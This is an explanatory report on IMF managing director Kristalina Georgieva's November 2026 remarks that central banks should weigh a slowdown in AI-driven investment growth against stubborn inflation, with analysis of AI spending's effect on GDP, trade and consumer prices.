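# IMF chief Kristalina Georgieva on AI-driven growth and central banks' fight against inflation (November 2026)

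## What Georgieva said and what was happening in the economy

On 6 November 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that central banks fighting inflation would have to take account of any slowdown in AI-driven growth. She was speaking at the IMF's headquarters in Washington, a day after US share prices fell steeply. AI-driven growth here means growth from AI investment, which is companies' spending on data centres, chips, power supply and related equipment and software to build and run AI. During 2026 that spending had helped to keep the world economy growing through a war in the Middle East and a sharp rise in oil prices.

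Georgieva said that if there were a "slowdown in the AI-driven growth impulse", central banks would need to factor it in when deciding what else to do about "stubborn inflation", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown* (2026). She was referring to the boost that rising AI investment gives to economic growth. She did not forecast a slowdown, ask for interest rate cuts, or repeat the estimate the IMF had published in October of what a slump in AI investment would cost the world economy.

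In *IMF总裁：各国央行需考量AI驱动增长或放缓*, a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Shi (2026) reported Georgieva's view that markets around the world were affected by worries that economies had come to depend too much on the AI investment boom and that shares and other assets had become too expensive. She said asset prices were swinging and would very likely continue to, which would make central banks' work harder when the risks to price stability were already growing. In the EconoTimes account, she said AI investment had sustained growth in some countries and softened the oil shock, but had also added to inflation and to worries about financial stability.

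The reports give different dates for Georgieva's comments on volatility and asset prices. EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Market Volatility Complicates Central Banks’ Inflation Fight* (2026), published on 9 November, dates them to 7 November and presents them as following remarks she made the day before. But Shi's dispatch includes the same comments under a Washington dateline of 6 November, and Xinhua posted it at 11:33 on 7 November Beijing time, which was 22:33 on 6 November in Washington. Unless she repeated herself on Saturday, she made all the remarks on Friday, 6 November. Neither outlet names the event where she spoke. The IMF does not seem to have published a transcript, so the record of her words rests on press accounts.

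### What the IMF can and cannot do

Governments set up the IMF in 1944 to keep the international monetary system stable. It is best known for lending to countries that have run short of foreign currency. It also reviews its members' economies, usually once a year, and trains their officials. An IMF policy paper from spring 2026 similarly listed its tools as advice, help in building expertise, and financing. Finance ministers and central bank governors from the IMF's 191 member countries gathered in Bangkok in October 2026 for the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank. Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks*, that members at the meetings called for more support for countries that war and high energy prices had left short of funds.

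None of this gives Georgieva any power over interest rates in Washington, Frankfurt or London. Central banks answer to the laws that created them. Congress set the goals of the US Federal Reserve, and a treaty among European states set those of the European Central Bank. In most rich countries, the law also bars the government from dictating interest rates. The IMF does have leverage over countries that borrow from it, because it attaches conditions to its loans and some of these can affect monetary policy. The big central banks whose decisions matter most for AI investment are not subject to such conditions.

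Her influence is informal. She meets the governors regularly, and the IMF's economists follow nearly every economy in the world, producing forecasts that finance ministries, banks and journalists use as a common benchmark. Those forecasts carry less official weight than people often give them. A disclaimer at the front of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the October edition of its main twice-yearly survey, attributes its views to IMF staff and not necessarily to the Executive Board or to member governments. So central bankers were free to ignore what Georgieva said on 6 November. She had taken the same line in August, when she told reporters that central banks must be "laser focused" on price stability, according to The Star's *IMF chief urges action on rising fiscal risks* (2026).

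### The fall in share prices

On Thursday 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index weighted heavily towards technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315. That left it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). According to Shi, all three main US indices (the Nasdaq Composite, the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average) had their largest one-day falls since April 2025, when President Trump's tariff announcements shook markets.

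Most explanations began with politics. The Democrats had won the midterm elections two days earlier, and Reuters, as relayed by EconoTimes, linked the fall to investors' concern that the new majority would scrutinise AI companies more closely and slow data centre construction. The concern had some basis, as congressional aides and advocates told Reuters that Democrats were planning legislation on AI systems and data centres for January, when they take control of Congress. The outgoing Republican Congress had mostly promoted AI and had passed no restrictions on it.

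Reuters also reported an older doubt about whether the companies spending so heavily on AI infrastructure would ever earn an adequate return, which had left AI shares vulnerable before the election. Once prices began to drop, margin calls pushed them down further. A margin call is a broker's demand for more cash from an investor who has bought shares with borrowed money, and an investor who cannot find the cash has to sell. The analysts in Shi's dispatch combined the two accounts, saying that the election result triggered the fall but that the underlying cause was a long build-up of overheated AI investment.

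Explanations of this sort are always partly guesswork, but the index numbers offer a rough check. A fall of 5.5% to 24,315 implies that the Nasdaq Composite had closed at around 25,730 the day before, already some 7% below its October record. More than half of the decline from the peak had therefore happened before 5 November. Investors may have been anticipating the election, but the result alone can hardly account for a slide that had started weeks earlier. Doubts about returns on AI spending fit the longer decline better.

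On 19 November the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell another 590 points, or about 2.2%, to 26,517, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026). The same article covers Georgieva's interview with Bloomberg Television in Shenzhen that day. She called the enthusiasm for AI "way too high", and said that the IMF did not see a major correction at that point but expected "perhaps a little bit more". Chipmakers fared worst. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). After a further drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (December 2026), only about half a percent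 below its close on 5 November.

Market swings matter to a central bank, whose job is to control consumer prices, partly because they change the cost of raising money without any decision by the bank. On 5 November investors moved out of shares and towards bonds. Such buying tends to lower the interest that governments and sound companies pay on new bonds, while falling share prices make it harder for riskier firms to raise money by selling shares. A central bank that has settled on a certain degree of restraint may then find that markets have tightened financial conditions for some borrowers and loosened them for others, and that both effects have reversed a week later.

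### The inflation that central banks were fighting

Headline inflation covers all consumer prices, so it reflects what households pay. Core inflation leaves out energy and food, whose prices swing for reasons such as wars and harvests that have little to do with the strength of demand in the economy. Core inflation is usually the better guide to where inflation will settle once a jump in energy prices has passed.

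At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the war that followed closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman through which about a fifth of the world's oil had travelled. Between February and April, annualised global headline inflation rose by almost four percentage points, while core inflation in most countries hardly moved. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reported that oil still cost more than $100 a barrel in mid-October. The average for 2026 as a whole is lower, near $96, presumably because the year began before the war and a short ceasefire lowered prices somewhat.

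In August Georgieva said that the world economy had handled the energy shock "better than we feared", according to The New Indian Express' *AI boom eased Hormuz energy shock, but developing countries lag* (2026), and she gave part of the credit to AI investment. Countries had also drawn down their oil and gas reserves, bought more energy from outside the Gulf and used more renewable power, according to The Straits Times' *IMF’s Georgieva says global economy weathering energy shock, sees fiscal concerns* (2026). Reserves can help only until they run out, and Georgieva pointed out in the same remarks, covered in The Free Press Journal's *Global Economy Caught Between Oil Shock And AI Investment Boom*, that they were shrinking as the northern winter approached.

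In October, IMF staff forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027. Their July forecast for 2026 had been 3.0%. Lawder attributes the upward revision largely to AI investment, which led the IMF to raise its forecasts for countries that build AI platforms and especially for those that supply the hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

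The news on inflation was worse. Hou (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, a detailed Chinese summary of the October survey, reports that the IMF forecasts global headline inflation of 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027, with energy and food behind most of the rise. The global figures are well above the 2% that most rich countries' central banks aim for because they include many poorer countries where prices normally rise faster. On this forecast, inflation will return to its 2025 rate of 4.1% in 2027, when prices will be about 13.5% higher than in 2024. Earlier editions of the survey had projected a steady decline in inflation. IMF staff had already concluded in the *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) that global disinflation, the gradual fall in the inflation rate, had stalled.

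Core inflation should come down too, but slowly. The table shows the IMF's growth forecasts for some large economies and the dates by which it expects their core inflation to return to 2%. Hou's text has "4%" for the euro area and the United States, almost certainly by mistake, because the sentence is about a return to 2%.

| Economy | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Core inflation back at 2% |
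|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 2.3% | mid-2028 |
| Euro area | 1.1% | 1.2% | mid-2028 |
| United Kingdom | 1.3% | 1.2% | end of 2027 |
| Japan | 0.7% | 0.7% | end of 2027 |

Inflation is "stubborn" in the sense that, if the IMF is right, the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank face well over another year of core inflation above target. That is the IMF's central forecast, which assumes no new shock. IMF staff saw the risks to growth as mainly on the downside, because a longer or wider war could push energy and food prices up again. Private forecasters were also raising their inflation forecasts. EconoTimes' *Price Outlooks Worsen for 2027 in 31 Economies, Reuters Poll Finds* (2026) describes a late-October Reuters survey of more than 500 economists, in which inflation forecasts for 2027 rose in 31 of 50 economies, although growth forecasts improved in 23.

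### How interest rates work, and why the kind of shock matters

A central bank's main tool against inflation is its policy rate, the short-term interest rate it sets. If it raises the rate by half a percentage point, commercial banks pay more for short-term money, or can earn more by leaving their own money at the central bank, so they charge more for loans. A firm that expected a new warehouse to return 7% a year, and could have borrowed at 6.75%, now has to pay about 7.25% and drops the plan. Households with new mortgages have less left to spend, and savings earn more. The currency often gains value, which makes imports cheaper. When customers spend less freely, firms find it harder to raise prices, and because they hire fewer people, wages tend to rise more slowly too.

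The interest rate after inflation is the one that matters to borrowers. Someone who pays 5% on a loan while prices rise by 3% a year pays about 2% in real terms. If inflation rises to 4%, the real rate falls to about 1%. So a central bank that holds its policy rate steady while people come to expect higher inflation makes credit cheaper, even if it doesn't intend to.

A change in the policy rate takes time to affect inflation because many mortgages have rates that are fixed for years, builders finish projects they have already begun, and many firms review prices and wages only once a year. Central banks commonly estimate that most of the effect takes one to two years to appear. The delay varies considerably between countries and periods, and nobody can measure it precisely.

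Whether a central bank should raise rates depends on what has pushed prices up. A demand shock, which is a sudden change in spending, moves output and prices in the same direction. When companies rush to build data centres, for example, electricians and equipment makers get more work and can charge more for it. If demand is too high, the central bank's choice is fairly easy, because a higher policy rate slows both spending and inflation.

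A supply shock is a sudden change in what the economy can produce or at what cost, and it moves output and prices in opposite directions. More expensive oil raises the cost of running lorries, heating greenhouses and making plastics. Firms charge more and sell less, and households that spend more on petrol have less for everything else. The policy rate is a poor tool against such a shock. Raising it deepens the loss of output and does not reopen a shipping lane, while lowering it supports output but leaves inflation unchecked. Central banks usually tolerate the first jump in prices if it looks temporary, and act if workers and firms begin to expect high inflation and build it into wages and prices. By November the energy shock had lasted more than eight months, so it was hard to keep calling it temporary.

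IANS's *IMF warns of AI, energy and debt crosscurrents* (2026) reported that Georgieva, in a speech in Singapore on 7 October, described the world economy as pulled between "a negative energy supply shock and a positive demand shock from AI". The two shocks have opposite effects on growth, because expensive oil holds output down and AI investment lifts it. But both raise prices, and the surge in AI spending will do so at least until AI makes the economy more productive. Hou notes that IMF staff still regarded those productivity gains as an open question. Central banks in late 2026 therefore faced inflationary pressure from both shocks, even though overall growth of 3.1% could look ordinary.

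Growth is also uneven across countries. According to Hou's summary of the IMF's count, 32 economies accounted for 95% of world growth in October, down from 54 in April. An oil importer with no AI industry faces the higher prices but gets little of the extra growth. Its central bank has less reason to worry about a slowdown in AI investment at home, though a slowdown elsewhere would still affect the country through trade and financial markets.

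Georgieva's remark matters in practice to central banks in countries with large AI investment because interest rates take time to affect prices. A rate that the Federal Reserve sets in late 2026 will have most of its effect on prices between late 2027 and late 2028, around when the IMF expects US core inflation to be back at 2%. The Fed has to choose a rate that suits the economy of that period, but it can only estimate whether companies will still be raising their AI investment by then.

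## How much economic growth comes from AI investment

By the autumn of 2026, the United States was spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them, according to Harvard economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). That is about 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. A central bank cannot tell from that share alone how much growth would disappear if the boom faded. Published estimates of AI's contribution to US growth range from nearly all of it to a small fraction, mostly because economists treat imported equipment differently and make different assumptions about what would have happened without the boom.

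### How investment enters GDP

Statisticians can measure GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C stands for consumer spending, I for investment, G for government spending, X for exports and M for imports. Investment means spending on new buildings, equipment, software, research and housing, plus any change in firms' stocks of unsold goods. Buying shares does not count, because it only moves existing assets from one owner to another.

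Consumers, companies and governments buy some goods from abroad, so statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, which measures only what the country produced. If an American company buys $3 million of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $3 million and US GDP stays the same. If the company pays an American builder $3 million for a hall to house the servers, GDP rises by nearly $3 million, the difference being the cost of any imported steel or wiring.

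GDP calculations subtract imports of AI equipment, but they also count the same chips and servers as investment or additions to stocks, which adds back about as much. Imports reduce a country's output only when they replace things it would otherwise have made itself. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, presents AI investment as slowing the US economy, because analysts at a firm called Euler calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter. That figure leaves out the offsetting investment and stocks.

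### Why the yearly increase matters

Growth is the change in GDP from one period to the next, so AI investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and its companies import 60% of what their AI projects need. If AI investment rises from 2 to 3, foreign suppliers provide 0.6 of the increase and domestic suppliers 0.4, which adds 0.4 percentage points to growth. The table follows the same economy for two more years, ignoring the small change in the size of GDP.

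| Year | AI investment | Increase on the year before | Percentage points added to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |

In general, AI investment's contribution to growth equals the increase in spending times the domestic share of that spending, divided by GDP. In year 4 companies spend 65% more on AI than in year 1, but AI investment adds nothing to growth because spending only matches the previous year's record. Builders and suppliers have the same amount of work as the year before. What Georgieva called the AI-driven growth impulse could therefore slow without any company cutting its spending. If companies did cut spending, AI investment would subtract from growth.

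Most AI investment comes from the hyperscalers, the few very large technology companies that build and run most of the data centres used for AI. In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, expected the five largest to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026 together (*Progress and peril*, 2026). For 2026 alone, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That comes to about $740 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (2026).

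The four companies planned to raise their spending by about $330 billion in 2026. To give the world economy an equal boost in dollars in 2027, they would have to spend about $1.07 trillion. Spending $900 billion would set another record by a wide margin, but the increase would be only about half as large as in 2026. These totals are a rough guide because they include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

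Together with Oracle, the companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). But that total includes leases of up to 30 years, so it is a poor guide to how much they will spend in 2027. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projected that the buildout would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). With spending at about 2.5% of GDP in 2026, later years would have to be well above that average. Even then, the direct effect on US growth could be modest. If AI investment rose by half a percent of GDP every year and three quarters of the increase was spent on imports, it would add about an eighth of a percentage point to growth each year.

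IMF staff assumed in their October forecasts that the boom in AI demand would moderate, according to AP's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). Their growth forecast for 2027 therefore already allows for some slowing.

### The US figures for the third quarter of 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September, up from 2.2% in the second quarter, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government agency that compiles the US national accounts. An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year; the increase over the three months was about 1.1%.

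The agency had first put growth at 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the upgrade to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending. But according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), the agency revised investment up mainly because it had new figures for software prices, which it uses to adjust companies' software spending for inflation. The agency raised its estimate of GDP growth in current dollars by 0.6 points, from 5.6% to 6.2%, so lower measured prices across the economy account for about a third of the 0.9-point revision to real growth.

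Equipment investment was very strong in both estimates. Spending on information-processing equipment, which includes servers, rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate, according to Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Housing investment fell by 3.3%, its sixth fall in seven quarters. Niu (2026) reported in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, for the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press, that business spending on all equipment grew by 21.8% in the revised figures.

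AI's share of the quarter's growth is much harder to measure because the national accounts have no category for it, but the first estimate allows a rough calculation. Equipment contributed 1.16 percentage points to growth, the most in six years, and intellectual property, which covers software and research, contributed just under half a point, according to Gulf Times' *Robust consumer spending, AI-related investment power US economy in third quarter* (2026). Together they made up nearly half of the 3.4% growth. Subtracting Euler's 1.5 points for imported AI equipment would leave almost none of that combined contribution.

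That subtraction is probably too severe. Companies stored some of the imported equipment, which counts as an addition to stocks, and rebuilding stocks contributed another 1.61 points. Kommersant reported that firms were buying ahead of a 15% tariff, due to take effect on 4 December, on polysilicon products such as the solar panels that power some data centres. The calculation also leaves out data centre buildings, which American workers put up. But it overstates AI's contribution by including every tractor and machine tool that businesses bought. The figures support little more than the looser conclusion that James Hamilton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, drew in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), that AI investment made a big contribution before subtracting imports and a more modest one afterwards.

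The boom looks larger in the same release's figure for final sales to private domestic purchasers, which grew at a rate of 5.8%. This measure adds consumer spending and private investment, excluding changes in inventories. Economists watch it because it cuts out volatile items and shows how strongly households and firms want to buy. Because it leaves out trade, it counts every imported server in full. Such demand matters to a central bank worried about inflation, but the measure is a poor guide to how much Americans produced.

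### Furman's estimate and the higher ones

Furman estimated how different the US economy would have been without the boom, rather than adding up categories. He used FRB/US, a large economic model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasts since 1996. He fed it the amount by which spending on computers, communications equipment and data centre construction exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. This excess started in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it went on imports, with import shares of about 90% for computers and 10% for construction. In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when the economy overheats.

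By the third quarter of 2026, US GDP was about 0.3% higher, and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower, than they would have been without the buildout. Including the stock-market boom that came with it, which encourages shareholders to spend more, raises the effect on GDP to about 0.6%. Both GDP figures are effects on the level of GDP after more than two years, so they aren't directly comparable with a yearly growth rate. Spread over the period, the buildout added a little over a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth, and the buildout and stock-market boom together added about a quarter of a point.

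A quarter of 1.3% is about 0.3%, so the import share alone accounts for almost all of the result. The extra spending by people who earned money from the buildout seems to have roughly offset the effect of higher interest rates. Furman's simulations also support the worked example. If spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, the rate he expected by the end of 2026, its effect on GDP reaches about 0.45% by the end of 2028 and then stops growing. If spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, the effect reaches about 0.7% by the same date.

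Furman calls the exercise "just one model". Trade data suggest that the import share may be above 75%, which would shrink the effect. But he also leaves out software, power supply and any productivity gains from using AI, which could make his estimate too low. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve economists also judged those productivity gains to be small so far.

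Higher estimates usually come from adding up the contributions of different kinds of spending. The Turkish news site Harici reported that Federal Reserve economists attributed about 0.73 percentage points of growth in the first quarter of 2026 to spending on software, data centres, energy infrastructure and computing hardware. That is about a third of the economy's 2.1% annual growth rate. Net imports of computers and their parts subtracted 0.45 points. Harici's wording suggests that the 0.73 already allows for imports, but if it does not, the contribution is nearer 0.3 points. Either figure is well above Furman's yearly average, partly because the economists counted more kinds of spending and did not consider what companies and households would have done without AI investment.

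Furman himself once gave a far higher number. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth (Fortune, 2025). Without AI, he said, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the difference. Economists at S&P Global found that data centres and related technology supplied 80% of the growth in private final demand over the same months. That measure does not subtract imports, and they cautioned that a large and growing share of the hardware came from abroad. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) similarly found that AI-related spending gave an outsized boost to demand but a smaller one to GDP in the first three quarters of 2025.

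| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Result | Are imports taken out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, buildout alone | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Level of GDP compared with no boom | 0.3% higher | Yes |
| Furman, with share prices | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Level of GDP compared with no boom | 0.6% higher | Yes |
| Federal Reserve economists, in Harici | First quarter of 2026 | Contribution to annualised growth | 0.73 of 2.1 points | Apparently |
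| Furman's earlier figure, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | Share of GDP growth | 92% | No |
| S&P Global | First half of 2025 | Share of growth in private final demand | 80% | No |

Georgieva's point was about what happens if the boom slows, so Furman's method fits it best. In an economy near full employment, few electricians are idle, so a data centre that hires them may be taking them from a factory or a block of flats. Furman found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and that spending on factory construction dropped by 22% in a year. Dean Baker (2026), an economist who regards AI as a bubble, argued in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI firms were drawing workers and materials away from other projects, and that this probably did more to hold them back than the rise in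 interest rates. If AI investment slowed, some of those projects could go ahead, but the gap would take time to close because builders cannot switch from data centres to flats immediately.

### Who gains abroad

The imports that statisticians subtract from US GDP are another country's exports. Worldwide, exports and imports cancel out, so every dollar of AI investment counts as production somewhere. This is why AI could hold up world growth while adding rather little to American growth, and why the largest gains relative to the size of the economy are in Asia.

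In the earlier example, the buyer's AI investment rises by 1, and 0.6 of that goes to foreign suppliers. If one country with a GDP of 20 supplies all of that 0.6 and spends a third of it on imported parts and materials, its output rises by 0.4, or 2% of its GDP. The buyer's output also rises by 0.4, but that is only 0.4% of its GDP of 100.

Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand are all in roughly the supplier's position, though their gains depend on what they make. A country that designs or manufactures advanced chips keeps much of their value, while one that assembles servers from bought-in parts keeps less. According to Niu, US data centres get a large share of their processors and memory chips from Asia, and many of their servers from assembly plants in Asia and Mexico. *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2025, dates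 the surge in US imports of such hardware to late 2023.

At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok, Georgieva said the AI investment boom could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in Asia's advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in its emerging ones, according to Business Standard's *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits* (2026). She did not explain how the IMF calculated these ranges. If they are right, even the low estimate of 0.2 points for emerging Asia is above the yearly average that Furman's estimate implies for US data centre building.

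Semiconductors, computers, components and telecommunications equipment made up 28% of US imports in the third quarter of 2026, according to Euler in Kommersant, though some of that went into ordinary laptops and phone networks rather than AI. Baker put the inflation-adjusted US trade deficit at an annual rate of $1.32 trillion, close to the record from early 2025, and attributed it mostly to imports of chips and related products, though a 5.4% fall in exports also contributed.

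Demand is also concentrated. IMF staff calculated in the October survey that AP covered that the United States and China accounted for more than three quarters of the world's net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. If American companies stopped increasing their orders, Asian exporters would have few other customers large enough to make up the difference. In the example, the supplier would lose 2 percentage points of growth as soon as its sales levelled off, while the buyer would lose only 0.4. If orders fell, US imports would fall too, which would limit the loss to US GDP and shift most of it to the countries that make the equipment. For South Korea or Taiwan, a US slowdown in AI investment would be an export shock, a sudden drop in foreign demand that their own central banks did not cause.

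The IMF's finding that 32 economies produce 95% of world growth reflects the effects of the war as well as AI. The war has hit many countries hard, and IMF staff expected the combined economy of the Middle East and Central Asia to shrink in 2026. They described growth as shifting between countries according to their exposure to the energy shock and the strength of AI-related demand. An economy can drop out of the 32 because oil became expensive, even if it lost no AI business.

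Many poor countries sell few chips or servers, and hyperscalers have built few data centres there. In the GDP formula, a fall in American AI investment does not directly change these countries' investment or exports. An AI slowdown would affect them mainly indirectly, through weaker sales to Asia or more expensive borrowing. Even with AI investment at a record, forecasts reported by AP already showed growth in developing and emerging economies that are more vulnerable to expensive oil and gas slowing from 4.5% in 2025 to 3.7% in 2026.

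## How AI spending raises prices now and could lower them later

The orders that lifted growth in South Korea and Taiwan also made computers more expensive for everyone else. In July 2026, US consumer prices for video and information-processing equipment, including computers, were 12.2% higher than a year earlier, according to *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* (Mehrotra and Waugh, 2026), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Between 2015 and 2019, these prices had fallen by 6.5% a year. The effect of AI investment is clearer in this category than in any other part of consumer prices, though the oil shock was still the main cause of the rise in world inflation.

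### Memory chips

Phones, laptops, games consoles and AI servers all need memory chips. A new memory factory takes years to build, so the makers of these products compete for a nearly fixed supply. Shu (2026), in *AI capacity crunch drives up consumer tech costs, deepening China's deflation*, reported that Huawei, Oppo, Xiaomi and Apple had raised the prices of some phones. A senior figure in China's technology industry told Shu that prices rose because memory suppliers were giving AI products priority, not because demand for phones was stronger.

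Computer memory that had cost $100 six months earlier sold for $300 in June, according to The Business Times' *AI boom drives memory chip prices to ‘insane’ levels in US* (2026). If a laptop that sells for $1,000 contains $50 of memory, tripling the price of memory adds $100 to the cost of making it, a tenth of its selling price. Apple raised its laptop and iPad prices by about 15% to 25% in June, and Microsoft announced a $100 increase for its Xbox console, according to AP's *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026). JPMorgan Chase economists estimated that by the end of 2026 some memory chips would cost up to five times as much as in 2024.

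When AI spending drives up demand for chips, laptop makers face a supply shock, and consumers can face higher prices even when their own spending is weak.

The Business Times reported that US consumer prices for computer software and accessories were 14.5% higher in May than a year earlier. The increase reached a record 17% in June, according to *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026). But households spend little of their money on these goods. Mehrotra and Waugh's broader equipment category makes up 2.4% of core spending in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation, so its 12.2% price rise adds about 0.3 percentage points to core inflation. Prices in the category normally fall, which would have subtracted about 0.15 points, so the total difference is a little over 0.4 points.

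Core PCE inflation was 3.3% in July, so the swing accounts for about a third of the gap between that rate and the Fed's 2% target. Mehrotra and Waugh estimated that tariffs contributed another 0.2 to 0.4 points. Other estimates of AI's effect are higher. AP reported that many economists expected AI investment to add about half a point to core prices by the end of 2026, and TD Economics' *US inflation crosscurrents* put its contribution so far that year at 0.7 to 0.8 points. Attributing all of this to AI slightly overstates its effect, since memory prices have always moved in long cycles.

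The way statisticians classified goods also raised measured inflation somewhat. The consumer "software" category included blank storage media such as flash drives, which had jumped in price because of AI demand. *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article (Horwich, 2026), reports that Federal Reserve economists thought storage media might explain about a quarter of the category's rise between November 2025 and March 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis planned to remove storage media from the category, starting with the August data. KPMG (2026) expected the bureau's September update of its methods to lower annual PCE inflation by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The US consumer price index gives technology goods a smaller weight than the PCE index does, as PIMCO's *US inflation measures tell two different stories* points out, so AI affects the consumer price index less.

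Memory costs were only beginning to show in core goods prices in some other advanced economies, according to Hou's summary of the IMF's October survey. IMF staff attributed the latest rise in US core inflation mainly to travel services. This is compatible with the Minneapolis figures, because more expensive flights and hotels can explain why core inflation rose over a few months, while computer prices help explain why it was already so far above target.

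### Electricity, construction and skilled labour

In many US wholesale electricity markets, the most expensive power station needed at a given hour sets the price for all the stations supplying power. A large data centre can therefore raise costs for every customer on the grid until new power stations open. Shortages of grid equipment raise bills more slowly, because a utility that pays more for transformers usually recovers the money from its customers over many years.

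In June the BIS warned that growing shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment could encourage overinvestment, because firms were signing long contracts to secure future capacity. By July US electricity prices were "jumping", in AP's word, as data centres absorbed a growing share of new generating capacity. But electricity makes up only about 2.5% of the US consumer price index, so an 8% rise in a year would add just 0.2 percentage points to headline inflation. Data centres would cause only part of that rise, because utilities also pay for fuel and storm repairs. Core inflation excludes household electricity bills.

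Some of the cost reaches core prices through businesses. Steelmakers blamed data centres for their higher electricity bills, according to Horwich, while data centre construction was pushing up the price of steel. Worldwide, the pressure on electricity prices should remain fairly small. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, an IMF blog article, Georgieva (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. Price rises are more likely where many data centres share one grid.

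AI spending had also increased demand for construction services, land and skilled labour before any broad gain in productivity, IMF staff said in the October survey, according to the China Securities Journal. Consumer price indices exclude land, so its price affects measured inflation only if it raises rents or business costs. Furman found that other building work had fallen, which limits the pressure on labour. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that total private investment had been roughly flat as a share of US GDP since 2018. A shortage of electricians who can wire a data centre could still push up their pay.

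The national wage figures do not suggest a general labour shortage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026) shows that labour costs per unit of output at US businesses outside farming were 1.8% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That pace is compatible with 2% inflation. If competition for skilled workers is raising prices, it is doing so in a few trades and regions.

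### Spending by people who feel richer

People who expect AI to raise their pay or profits may spend the money before they earn it. Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) calls this an unseen wealth effect, in addition to the visible one from rising share prices. McKay doubted that many households expect a richer economy to make them richer. Americans were saving unusually little of their income, which fits the theory, but they may instead have been using their savings to pay higher bills.

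There is better evidence that rising share prices increase spending. The S&P 500 rose 80% between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and late July 2026. McKay estimated that shareholders spend about 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of share wealth, which implies extra consumption of 0.5% to 1% of GDP. The richest tenth of households own almost 90% of American shares and mutual funds, so they do most of the extra spending.

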